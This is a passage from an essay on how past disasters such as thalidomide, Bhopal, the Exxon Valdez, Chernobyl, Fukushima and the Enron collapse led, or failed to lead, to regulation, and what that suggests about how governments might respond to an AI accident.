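The 1962 amendments grew out of hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver began in 1959, mainly because he thought patients were paying too much for drugs. Before the thalidomide disaster, his original bill failed to find enough support in the Senate, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also prescribed for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly outside the United States. In the United States, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had refused to approve it because she wasn't satisfied with the safety evidence.

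The manufacturer's American partner had nevertheless given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors for what it called clinical trials. About 20,000 patients took them, including at least 207 pregnant women, and seventeen of the women later reported having deformed infants. In July 1962 Kefauver, who thought his bill was losing momentum, alerted the press. Congress passed a heavily revised version in October, after legislators had removed most of the provisions on price competition, his original aim.

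The best-known part of the new law required companies to prove that a drug worked, but thalidomide was an effective sedative that turned out to be dangerous. Other parts of the law addressed that danger more directly. Companies now needed the FDA's explicit approval to sell a drug, whereas before they could start selling if the agency did not object in time. They also faced much stricter rules for trials. The law was partly a targeted response to the disaster and partly an older reform that the disaster helped to pass.

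Congress passed the 1938 drug law after diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent in an elixir, killed people. Because the law covered new drugs in general, it gave FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey the power she used 24 years later to keep thalidomide off the American market. A ban on diethylene glycol in medicines would have addressed the elixir just as directly but done nothing about thalidomide.

### Bhopal and the Exxon Valdez

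In December 1984 a toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed several thousand people. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company that made the same gas at Institute, West Virginia. In August 1985 a different chemical leaked from the Institute plant and sent more than 100 people to hospital, which made it harder for the company to argue that its American plant was safer.

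Unions and environmental groups had already won "right-to-know" laws in several states and cities, which required companies to disclose the dangerous chemicals they used. Congress was also renewing Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste, so supporters of a national right-to-know law could add it to that bill. President Reagan signed the combined bill in October 1986, 22 months after Bhopal. Companies had to tell local emergency planners what chemicals they held, and many had to publish how much they released each year.

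The 1986 law did very little to make a plant less likely to explode. Information helps a fire brigade respond, and disclosure can embarrass a company into using less of a chemical, but residents of Institute might reasonably have wanted more. In 1987, an observer could easily have concluded that Bhopal had produced only a disclosure law. Congress added requirements for preventing accidents in 1990, after further disasters at American plants.

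The tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had argued for roughly fifteen years over who should pay for oil spills. One obstacle to a federal law was that shipping companies wanted it to override stricter state laws, which many coastal states opposed. More spills kept the subject in the news, including three within two days in June 1989, off Rhode Island, in the Delaware River and near Houston. In the final votes, the House passed the Oil Pollution Act 360 to 0 and the Senate passed it 99 to 0, and President Bush signed it in August 1990. The act increased shipowners' liability, left states free to impose more, and required new tankers to have double hulls, with older ships to be phased out over 25 years.

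| Disaster | Harm | What Congress passed | Time to enactment | What existed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | More than 100 deaths | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | 8 months | A drug bill, stuck for five years |
| Thalidomide, 1962 in the US | About 10,000 children with birth defects worldwide | Drug Amendments of 1962 | 3 months from the US publicity | A stalled bill on drug prices and marketing |
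| Bhopal, 1984 | Several thousand deaths | Right-to-know law, 1986 | 22 months | State and city laws, and the Superfund bill |
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | 11 million gallons of oil | Oil Pollution Act, 1990 | 17 months | Oil-liability bills, stuck for about fifteen years |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 11 deaths, over 130 million gallons of oil | No comprehensive offshore safety law | None | A bill on energy leasing from 2009 |

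The death toll is a poor guide to how quickly Congress acted. Congress acted fastest after a disaster that the United States had largely avoided, and slowest after the deadliest one, which happened on the other side of the world.

### Why Deepwater Horizon was different

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked for 87 days. The spill was much larger than the one from the *Exxon Valdez*, people could watch it live on an underwater camera, and they readily blamed BP. In July the House passed, by only 209 to 193, a bill that would have tightened safety rules and removed a $75 million limit on damages. The Senate never voted on it.

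A bill was already pending here too, but its sponsor had introduced it in 2009 to reform the leasing of federal land and waters for energy, and it also covered royalties and conservation funding. Anyone who disliked any of these provisions had a reason to oppose the whole bill. Senate leaders were meanwhile trying to pass a wider energy bill, the same summer climate legislation collapsed. By contrast, the oil-liability bills of the 1980s had been through years of negotiation on a fairly narrow subject.

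The politics were also less favourable. Gulf states suffered from the spill but depended on drilling for jobs, and many of their politicians were angrier about the government's temporary halt to deepwater drilling than about the lack of a new law. Small drilling companies argued that unlimited liability would make them uninsurable. BP had agreed in June to set up a $20 billion compensation fund, which reduced the pressure on Congress to help the victims. BP stopped the leak on 15 July, two weeks before the House voted. The Republicans won the House in November.

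President Obama's administration could also do a lot without Congress, because the Interior Department already had wide powers, which it had used badly. The department issued new drilling rules and broke up the agency responsible for offshore oil, which had been collecting revenue from the companies whose safety it was supposed to police. In 1937, by contrast, the FDA needed a new law because it had no power to require safety tests.

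It is less clear whether the reorganisation made drilling safer. Peters and Hogwood report the standard complaint that reorganisations rearrange offices without changing what they do, though they also think that a new position in government can change the instructions an office receives. Separating revenue collection from safety oversight did address a plausible cause of lax supervision. But a later administration can undo a department's rules more easily than it can undo a statute, and in 2019 the Trump administration loosened some of the well-control rules the Obama administration had issued in 2016.

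Congress did agree on one measure, a 2012 law that directed 80% of certain pollution penalties from the spill to the Gulf states. Like the hearings after hurricanes, the law was mainly about money for the places the disaster had hit.

### What the cases have in common

*Policy Shock*, a 2017 book edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, compares responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in several rich democracies. The responses range from cosmetic measures that hide inaction to tighter standards and rebuilt institutions. In *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, a presentation from the same project, Balleisen (2014) lists conditions that favour significant change over cosmetic change. It helps if the government has already worked on a reform that opponents have blocked, if the harm is severe, and if the story has clear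 victims and villains. People must also feel that the same thing could happen to them, which depends on how near they are to the disaster and whether they use similar technology. Several crises in a row can build pressure and give people time to improve their proposals.

The list fits Bhopal well, since the later leak at Institute, West Virginia, made it much harder for Americans to see the danger as foreign. The *Exxon Valdez* fits too, because reform had been blocked and more spills followed. Deepwater Horizon fits less well. It caused severe harm off the American coast, with obvious victims and an obvious villain, so someone using the list in May 2010 would probably have predicted a major law. Balleisen instead suggests, with a question mark, that the response was "limited/cosmetic".

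In a talk for the same project, Wiener (2014) says that crises sometimes lead to regulatory change. He points out that people judge an event against what they are used to, so the same accident may cause more of a scandal in a safer society. This could help explain why both houses of Congress united in 1990 over a spill that killed no one at the time.

Regulatory change after a crisis is also slow. Balleisen estimates that it often takes a decade or more, because investigators have to establish causes and officials have to design and carry out policies. The dates in the table understate the delay because they only show when the president signed each law. Under the Oil Pollution Act, the last single-hulled tankers did not have to leave American waters until 2015. A ten-year delay is tolerable for ships, but an AI company may replace its models many times in that period.

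### Did the laws work?

The most famous criticism of these laws is the economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of the drug amendments. He estimated that American companies would have introduced about 40 new drugs a year after 1962 if the earlier relationship between market size and the number of new drugs had continued, but they introduced only about 16. He also examined whether the missing drugs would have been useless anyway. If many of the drugs prescribed before 1962 had been worthless, doctors should have stopped prescribing them after trying them, but he found little evidence of this. He concluded that the law had harmed patients on balance, about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their prescriptions would have.

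Peltzman probably blamed the law for too much. The number of new American drugs had started falling before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had also tightened its safety checks but did not require the same proof that drugs worked. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell roughly sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the American number would otherwise have fallen only as much as Britain's, American regulation halved it, which is still a large effect.

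Peltzman's evidence that the old drugs worked is weaker than it seemed. The 1962 law made the FDA review drugs it had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. By 1984 it had dealt with 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them ineffective. Doctors had evidently kept prescribing many drugs that did nothing for the condition on the label. *Need for NAMs*, a 2026 review of failures in drug development, also cites some researchers who argue that demanding rules make companies more selective, so a larger share of the drugs they develop wins approval. If they are right, many of the new drugs lost under stricter rules would have had little value.

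The 1962 law probably delayed or prevented some useful drugs while also removing many useless ones, and a count of new drugs cannot show which effect was larger. People who died because a drug was delayed would not have known it existed, so they had no reason to complain to Congress. Hardly anyone holds hearings on whether a regulation was too strict. *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret* (Bennear, 2017) notes that the usual question after a crisis is why we didn't do more to prevent it.

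*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, a 2026 critique of animal testing, goes further than Peltzman and calls the rules of 1938 and 1962 examples of "crisis-driven regulatory panic". It points out that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals, so the obvious tests would have missed the danger. Later experiments did find similar defects in rabbits, but the example is still a fair warning about laws that reassure the public without addressing the cause. It is a weak objection to the 1938 law, because simple animal tests would have revealed that the elixir was lethal, according to Ballentine, though that account appeared in the FDA's own magazine.

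Large oil spills from tankers have become much rarer, but the Oil Pollution Act cannot account for all of the decline. According to ITOPF, a body that shipowners fund to advise on spills, tankers worldwide had about 25 spills of more than 700 tonnes a year in the 1970s, about 9 in the 1980s, nearly 8 in the 1990s, about 3 in the 2000s and about 2 in the 2010s. Most of the decline therefore came before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. Since the law passed in August 1990, no tanker in American waters has spilled even a tenth as much as the *Exxon Valdez* did.

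The later decline is consistent with the effect of double hulls, which spread slowly as owners replaced their ships. The American law also led other countries to adopt a similar requirement in 1992, since few owners wanted to build tankers that could not visit American ports. Tsz Leung Yip, Wayne Talley and Di Jin estimated in 2011 that a double hull reduces the size of a spill from a tanker accident by 62% on average. Better navigation and the fear of enormous damages must also have helped, and nobody can separate these causes cleanly. But the law clearly passes the test of cause, and oil kept arriving by sea.

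The right-to-know law is the hardest to judge by results. Reported chemical releases fell by almost half in about a decade, but companies estimated their own releases, and some of the decline came from changes in their estimation methods. The figures also cover mostly routine pollution, so they provide little evidence about whether the law made another Bhopal less likely.

### The disasters that changed nothing

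All but one of these cases are famous partly because a law followed, which makes disasters seem more likely to lead to laws than they are. Suppose a country has 200 serious accidents in fifty years and passes ten safety laws, each after a different accident. Someone who studies only the laws will find an accident behind each one and miss the 190 accidents, 95% of the total, that led to no law. People who hope for a warning shot mostly hear about the accidents that led to laws, but they need to know what share of all accidents did.

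The best way to check whether disasters lead to policy change is to start from a list of disasters compiled without looking at what happened next. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) did this for natural hazards in 85 countries. It measured how frequent and severe each country's floods, storms and other disasters were between 2007 and 2011, compared with that country's own history. It then used the countries' ratings of their own progress, on a scale of 1 to 5, to see whether their policies for reducing disaster risk improved between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015.

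Most countries reported some progress, but those with worse disasters did not report more. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative whether Nohrstedt and colleagues counted deaths, people affected, economic losses or the number of events, and it did not depend on how good a country's policies were at the start. Chile and Japan both had unusually severe disasters, but Chile reported a large improvement and Japan almost none.

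Nohrstedt's result is the best evidence here against the idea that disasters generally lead to reform, but it doesn't transfer neatly to AI. Governments assessed their own work, and a law that took ten years to arrive would fall outside the study period. More importantly, lawmakers have options after an industrial disaster that they lack after a natural one, such as requiring manufacturers to prove a product is safe before releasing it. The result is a reason to doubt that damage alone produces reform, but other factors may still produce it.

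Industrial disasters can also fail to produce lasting or complete safety rules. In 2013 a fertiliser depot in the town of West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. The US Environmental Protection Agency strengthened its accident rules nearly four years later, withdrew most of the changes in 2019 and brought many of them back in 2024. It still had not added ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser that exploded, to the list of chemicals the rules cover.

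Drugs offer a closer comparison, because some of the forgotten poisonings came just before the elixir deaths. Ballentine quotes the FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, reminding the public after those deaths that dinitrophenol, another new drug, had killed and blinded people and was still doing so. Campbell also pointed out that cinchophen, a painkiller often recommended for rheumatism, had caused fatal liver damage. The same law had failed to stop any of the three products, and the bill to replace it was already in Congress while dinitrophenol was harming people. But the victims of dinitrophenol and cinchophen fell ill one at a time, over years, whereas the elixir killed more than 100 people in two months, and chemists could identify the poison within days.

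## How fear of an accident can restrict a technology too much: nuclear power

Dinitrophenol harmed people one at a time, and Congress did nothing until a more dramatic poisoning occurred. People can also make the opposite mistake, becoming so afraid of a rare and dramatic accident that they give up a technology and rely on something that kills more people less visibly. Many economists think this happened to nuclear power after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and some people who hope for advanced AI worry that a disaster could have the same effect on AI. The economists are at least partly right, but the accidents explain less of nuclear power's decline than people usually assume.

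### How fear becomes a demand for restriction

In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to pesticides. Two qualities best explained the ratings. One was *dread*, which people felt about harm that was catastrophic, fatal and outside their control. The other was *unfamiliarity*, which described dangers that were new, invisible or poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored near the top on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Its annual death toll mattered much less to them than to experts.

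Slovic also argued that people treat an accident in an unfamiliar system as a signal of worse to come. A train crash can kill dozens without changing how people view trains, but a small reactor accident makes people suspect that the engineers have lost control of a technology they never fully understood.

The legal scholar Sunstein (2002) argued in *Probability Neglect* that strong emotions make people focus on how bad an outcome would be and largely ignore how likely it is. His main evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people to imagine facing some chance of either a $20 penalty or a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. The median person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of the penalty and $18 to avoid a 99% chance, which is roughly what an economist would expect. For the shock, the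 figures were $7 and $10, but someone who would pay $10 to avoid a 99% chance of a shock should pay only about 10 cents to avoid a 1% chance.

The payments were hypothetical, and Sunstein's own experiment gave a weaker result. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from their drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, a tenfold increase in the risk raised the average payment from $71 to $194. When he described it gruesomely, the average rose from $133 to $241. The proportional increase was smaller with the gruesome description, as he had predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant.

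Sunstein also describes the "certainty effect", in which people will pay far more to remove the last bit of a risk than to reduce a larger risk by the same amount. This may explain why closing every reactor appeals to voters more than installing better cooling pumps. But closing reactors removes only the risk from reactors, and the electricity must then come from another source with its own risks.

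Fear also spreads between people, in a process that Timur Kuran and Sunstein called an availability cascade in 1999. People judge how common a danger is partly by how easily they can think of an example, so a widely reported accident makes the danger seem more common. Those who know little about it take other people's alarm as evidence, and their own alarm then persuades others. Some people doubt the danger is so serious but keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous. Campaigners, journalists and companies with something to gain keep supplying examples. Politicians then face demands for action from many people, few of whom have looked into the question independently.

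Slovic thinks the public is right to care about things that a count of deaths leaves out, such as whether people chose a risk and whether it falls unfairly on a few of them. Sunstein partly agrees, but thinks that ordinary people and experts disagree mostly because ordinary people neglect probability. He also argues in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that reminding people of a real disaster can lead them to protect themselves against a danger they had ignored. So anyone who hopes that a warning shot will make people take a danger seriously is relying on the same psychology that could make them overreact.

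### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979 a valve at the Three Mile Island plant stuck open and let cooling water escape from a reactor. The operators thought the valve had closed because of a misleading indicator light. They believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. People living nearby received less radiation on average than from a chest X-ray, but more than 100,000 of them left home for a few days.

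Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio, and the operators had made a similar mistake. They caught the mistake in time, but no effective warning reached the operators in Pennsylvania. President Carter's commission on the accident put much of the blame on training, management and the failure to learn from earlier incidents.

The response dealt with these causes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, required better training, clearer control rooms and emergency plans. Before the end of 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff to inspect each plant, grades it in private, and sends reports of near misses to the other plants. The companies had a strong reason to cooperate, because another accident at the worst-run plant could have closed every plant. A typical reactor had about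 seven unplanned emergency shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, although competition between electricity companies probably explains some of the improvement.

But the same reforms could stop a plant altogether. A company finished building the Shoreham reactor on Long Island in the 1980s, at a cost of more than $5 billion. A new rule required the plant to have an approved emergency plan, which gave the local government something close to a veto. The county refused to take part in a plan because it thought nobody could evacuate Long Island safely, and Shoreham never sold any electricity commercially.

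The American nuclear boom, though, was already ending before the accident at Three Mile Island. Electricity companies ordered 41 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, the year before the accident, and they eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil crisis, then grew much more slowly, so companies needed fewer new plants. Building them had also become much more expensive. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found in 2016 that construction costs per unit of capacity roughly tripled among reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident. After the accident, the regulator stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and ordered changes to half-built plants while interest rates were very high. This made the decline worse and probably removed any chance of an early recovery.

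### Chernobyl, 1986

The Chernobyl explosion was far worse. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and the reactor burned in the open air for days. Russell's figure of 4,000 deaths matches a projection for the people who received the most radiation. Wikipedia's *Chernobyl disaster* gives a 2006 World Health Organization projection of 9,000 deaths among a larger population in Ukraine, Belarus and Russia. Both figures are calculated from estimated doses because doctors can't distinguish most cancers caused by the radiation from those people would have developed anyway.

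The Soviet Union had the most reason to fear nuclear power after the Chernobyl accident, but it restricted the technology less than some other countries did. Soviet engineers corrected some of the design flaws in reactors of the same type, and the government restarted Chernobyl's undamaged reactors in late 1986 and 1987. In Italy, which had suffered far less, voters backed three anti-nuclear proposals in a 1987 referendum, and the government closed the last reactors by 1990. Mehic (2023), in *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents*, compared Swedish municipalities that received different amounts of fallout from Chernobyl. People in the more contaminated places were more likely to vote for the Green Party, even after he adjusted for their earlier views on nuclear power. The change came from voters who followed local media closely, as we would expect if news coverage spreads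 fear.

Fear also helped nuclear power's competitors. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, found that fossil fuel interests donated more to members of Congress after Chernobyl, and that their donations became associated with votes against nuclear power, including in comparisons of the same politician's votes over time. Newspapers with more fossil fuel advertising began to publish more anti-nuclear articles. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but they did not speak more about other threats to public safety.

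Makarin and colleagues also estimate how many years of life the world lost by building fewer reactors after Chernobyl. They extended the earlier trend in reactor construction, used satellite data from 2000 to 2020 to estimate how nuclear plants affect air pollution, and converted the extra pollution into lost years. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* reports their estimate that the world has 389 fewer nuclear plants because of Chernobyl, almost entirely because democracies slowed construction. They estimate the loss at 318 million years of life, including 141 million for Americans. This estimate comes from a preliminary version of the study, and they warn that the figure "should not be interpreted literally".

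The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that construction would have continued at the old pace. A reactor often took ten years or more to build, and most of the plants that opened in the early 1980s had been ordered before the oil crisis. American companies had ordered none since 1978, so openings would have dwindled around 1990 even without Chernobyl. This weakens the study's claim, repeated in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), that Chernobyl ended nuclear construction in the United States. Makarin and colleagues point out that the number of American reactors kept growing after Three Mile Island, but those reactors had been ordered before that accident. The price of oil had also more than halved in the months before Chernobyl, which made alternatives to fossil fuels less attractive.

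The harm to health from replacing nuclear power with coal is much more certain than its size. According to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*, the US National Research Council estimated in 2010 that replacing the country's 104 reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands more early deaths every year. At that rate, a few years of extra coal would kill as many people as Chernobyl is projected to kill in total.

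Stopping construction did not necessarily make the remaining nuclear plants safer either. Makarin and colleagues found that democracies met rising demand partly by running old reactors past their planned retirement dates, and that older reactors have more accidents. Having fewer reactors does reduce the chance of a meltdown, a benefit the researchers say they cannot reliably value. But a government that refuses to license new designs while extending the life of old reactors may be left relying on the plants that are more prone to accidents.

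### Fukushima, 2011

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami killed about 18,000 people in Japan and cut off the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where three reactors melted down. The radiation has killed very few people so far, if any. *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) cites a projection of 130 eventual deaths from the radiation and a count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation.

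By May 2012 every reactor in Japan had stopped. Nuclear power had supplied over 30% of the country's electricity, and companies replaced it mostly with imported coal, gas and oil. Electricity prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region but by about 15% in places that had used little nuclear power. Neidell and colleagues used these differences, along with monthly data from 21 large cities between 2007 and 2014, to estimate how the shutdown affected health.

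They first estimated that households cut their electricity use by about 3% when the price rose 10%. Most heating in Japan runs on electricity, so they also examined whether cold weather killed more people when electricity was more expensive. It did, but only when the temperature fell below freezing. Combining the estimates gave about 320 extra deaths a year in the 21 cities, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. The cities hold 28% of Japan's population, and if the rest of the country responded in the same way to similar weather, the national total would be over 4,500.

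Neidell and colleagues conclude that higher prices killed more people than the accident. This conclusion depends on the extrapolation, because the 1,280 deaths in the cities are slightly fewer than the 1,362 we get by adding the projected radiation deaths to the evacuation deaths. However, most of the evacuation deaths also resulted from how people responded to the danger. Some evacuation was clearly necessary, but if we count those deaths as part of the response, the response killed far more people than the radiation is projected to, even without the extrapolation.

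It was sensible for Japan to inspect its other reactors. The accident had shown that at least one plant lacked adequate protection from tsunamis, and the regulator had missed it. Closing each plant for several months to check its safety might well have been worth a higher electricity bill. But apart from two reactors that ran for a little over a year from July 2012, none restarted until August 2015, and a delay that long needs a stronger justification.

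Germany, which has no comparable earthquakes or tsunamis, reacted to the Fukushima accident by closing reactors permanently. Sixteen days after the accident, the Greens won enough seats in Baden-Württemberg's state election to lead its government, ending 58 years of conservative rule. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had already ordered the oldest reactors shut down, and that summer parliament voted to close the rest by the end of 2022.

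Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, estimated that the phase-out cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly power plant data to predict what each plant would have produced if the closed reactors had stayed open, and compared that with actual production. Coal plants and imports made up most of the difference. News reports often give the higher figures in their working paper. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, for example, reports an annual cost of $12.2 billion, well above the published range.

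Germany passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, under a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens. Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years in late 2010, a few months before the Fukushima accident, and reversed the extension after it. Without Fukushima, Germany would probably have kept the extension for a while, but under the 2002 law several of the reactors that closed in 2011 would have closed within a few years anyway. The billions a year are therefore the cost of closing reactors early, and how much of that cost we blame on panic over Fukushima depends on whether we think the extension would have lasted without the accident.

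Jarvis and colleagues think policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of an accident to justify the closures, and a rough calculation supports this view. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and had two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima, or one every 7,250 reactor-years. At that rate, ten reactors would have a 1 in 725 chance of such an accident each year. If an accident cost €500 billion, more than twice the Japanese government's 2016 estimate for Fukushima, closing the ten reactors would save about €0.7 billion a year on average. Even the low estimate of the phase-out's cost is over four times that. Someone could defend the closures by assuming a much costlier accident or by counting nuclear waste, but they would need to explain why German reactors were several times more dangerous than the world average.

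Governments can reverse such decisions, but slowly. *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again* (Isachenkov, 2026) describes renewed interest in nuclear power as war disrupts energy supplies. Many countries have lost the engineers and suppliers who knew how to build reactors cheaply. According to Makarin and colleagues, the estimated cost of two reactors in Georgia, among the first started in the United States in decades, rose from $14 billion to $23 billion during construction. Recent Chinese reactors took four to six years to build and cost about $2 billion each.

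### Whether AI could go the same way

Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread fear of advanced AI, told UnHerd in 2023 that he had begun to worry the fear might become excessive. AI could become so stigmatised that nobody dared to say anything positive about it, which might lead to a "permafrost", in effect a permanent ban. He thought this unlikely, but less unlikely than it had been a year earlier. The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* used his remarks as evidence that people who warn about AI had gone too far, but Bostrom also said in the interview that there should be slightly more concern than there was.

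He fears a ban because other technologies could also kill everyone, and a safe superintelligence could protect us from them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advanced biotechnology and nanotechnology each carry a 5% risk of extinction and AI carries 10%. If AI comes first and removes the other dangers, the total risk is 10%. If AI comes last, humanity has to survive all three, and the total risk is about 19%. Waiting would then lower the total risk only if the extra time cut the risk from AI to less than about 0.3%.

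This argument is much stronger against a thousand-year delay than a five-year one. A short delay adds little risk from the other technologies, and Bostrom says in the UnHerd interview that we need some time to prepare. The argument also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first will use it to protect everyone else.

People who favour strict limits on AI can reply that the comparison with nuclear power fails because AI's worst case is far worse. Chernobyl was close to the worst that a single civilian reactor could do, and it killed thousands of people, while air pollution kills millions every year. If AI could kill everyone, a restriction that would be absurd for reactors might be justified, as the calculation about a ten-year halt showed.

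Sunstein provides some support for this reply. Probability neglect is an error when we know the probabilities, but he says people might do well to concentrate on the worst case when nobody can assign them. We can estimate the risk from reactors by dividing the number of accidents by years of operation. Superintelligence has no such record, and informed people's estimates of the chance that it causes extinction differ by a factor of several hundred.

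But opponents of nuclear power also believed that the worst case was far larger than anything that had happened, and some had serious qualifications. A large enough imagined disaster can justify almost any restriction. Anyone who uses this reply should therefore explain how the catastrophe would happen and how the restriction would prevent it. People who expect AI to cause extinction have at least tried to do this.

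AI also differs from nuclear power in ways that might protect it from a lasting freeze. Hundreds of millions of people use AI directly, whereas hardly anyone using electricity thinks about the reactor that produced it. People who like a technology tend to think less about its dangers. A reactor also needs a licence and a site, so a county that opposes it can stop it, but copies of an open-weight model can run almost anywhere. A frightened government might find it much easier to block AI data centres than to block AI itself.

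The severity of the worst case can justify restrictions only on systems that might cause it. In the hypothetical blackout, a parliament that banned machine learning from all essential services could not justify the ban by citing the risk of extinction, because software that detects sepsis poses essentially no such risk. The ban would resemble Germany's replacement of nuclear power with coal, and the patients who died without the software would be as hard to identify as the people killed by coal smoke.

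## How industry shapes the rules written after a crisis: finance

The fossil fuel interests that gained from public fear of reactors after Chernobyl were the nuclear industry's competitors. In finance, the companies that a new law is supposed to restrain usually help to shape it, and they keep trying to influence it long after the public has lost interest. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks laws passed after a crash are mostly bad because Congress writes them in a panic. But John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, thinks Congress can rarely pass such laws at any other time, and that the damage comes later, when lobbyists weaken them.

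### Panic or lobbying

*The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) examines the law on company accounts that Congress passed in 2002 after frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Campaigners had promoted several of its provisions for years and now offered them as remedies for Enron, although some had little to do with Enron's collapse. Congress overlooked or ignored existing studies suggesting that these provisions would not work.

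She later extended this argument to financial law in general. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* sets out her "Iron Law", which has four parts. Congress passes major financial laws in a crisis, before anyone knows much about what happened. It therefore picks ready-made solutions that fit the problem badly. Markets are too unpredictable for anyone to avoid mistakes, and the American system makes flawed laws hard to repeal. The Regulatory Review reports that she wants every such law to carry a sunset clause.

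Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, starts from the economist Mancur Olson's theory that large, scattered groups are bad at defending their interests. Suppose a rule would save 100 million investors $10 a year each and cost ten banks $100 million a year each. Both totals are $1 billion a year. But hardly any investor will give up an afternoon to fight for $10, while each bank can justify spending millions on lobbyists, so in normal times the banks win.

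A crisis makes investors angry enough for an ambitious politician to organise them, and a law passes. Once the anger fades, regulators write the detailed rules more cautiously and enforce them half-heartedly, and Congress starts to cut back the law. Coffee calls this rise and fall the "Regulatory Sine Curve". He thinks the pattern is worst for rules on systemic risk, the danger that failing firms will bring down the financial system. Even pension funds and unions, which usually speak for investors, may side with the banks if stricter rules would reduce lending and cost jobs.

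Romano and Coffee both assume that major financial laws mostly follow crises, but *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) disputes this. In 1999, for example, Congress passed a major law during a boom, allowing commercial banks to combine with investment banks and insurers, as the industry had wanted for years. Coffee can explain such an exception more easily than Romano can. Under Romano's theory, the bad provisions of a crisis law should last, while Coffee's theory implies that the good ones should erode.

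### Sarbanes-Oxley in 2002

Enron, an energy trading company that had hidden its debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. Representative Michael Oxley introduced a bill in February 2002, and the House passed it in April by 334 to 90, according to ProPublica's record of the bill, *H.R.3763*. It then stalled in the Senate, where Democrats wanted tougher rules than Republicans did. By June the majority leader hoped at best for a vote after the August recess, and opponents said the time to act on Enron had passed.

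On 26 June the news broke that WorldCom, a telephone company, had misreported billions of dollars in costs. The Senate began debating the bill on 8 July. On 25 July the House approved the final version by 423 to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0, and President Bush signed it on 30 July, 34 days after the WorldCom news.

Romano is right that some of the law received almost no discussion. Of the 53 senators who spoke about the bill, eight mentioned the new rules for audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's accounts, and six mentioned loans to executives. Both houses had planned only to make companies disclose such loans, but the Senate then banned them through an amendment it adopted without debate.

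However, the process was hasty mainly in its last five weeks. House hearings had begun in December, and the Senate committee had bargained for months. Relying on ready-made ideas is also not a fault in itself. The drug bill that passed in 1938, after the elixir deaths, was a good bill that was already five years old.

Romano's history also contains some of the best evidence for Coffee's theory. In 2000 Arthur Levitt, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market, tried to stop accounting firms from selling most consulting services to companies they audited. An auditor who earns a lot from consulting may hesitate to upset the client. The accountants defeated the plan with support from both political parties, but Congress adopted much of it less than two years later.

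Studies of auditors' consulting work supported Levitt no more than before, but the accountants had lost their influence. Between January and July 2002, 77% of business stories on the main evening news were about corporate scandals, up from 11% a year earlier. According to a trade newspaper cited by Romano, the industry's lobbying "effectively stopped the day WorldCom hit".

### What the law cost and what it achieved

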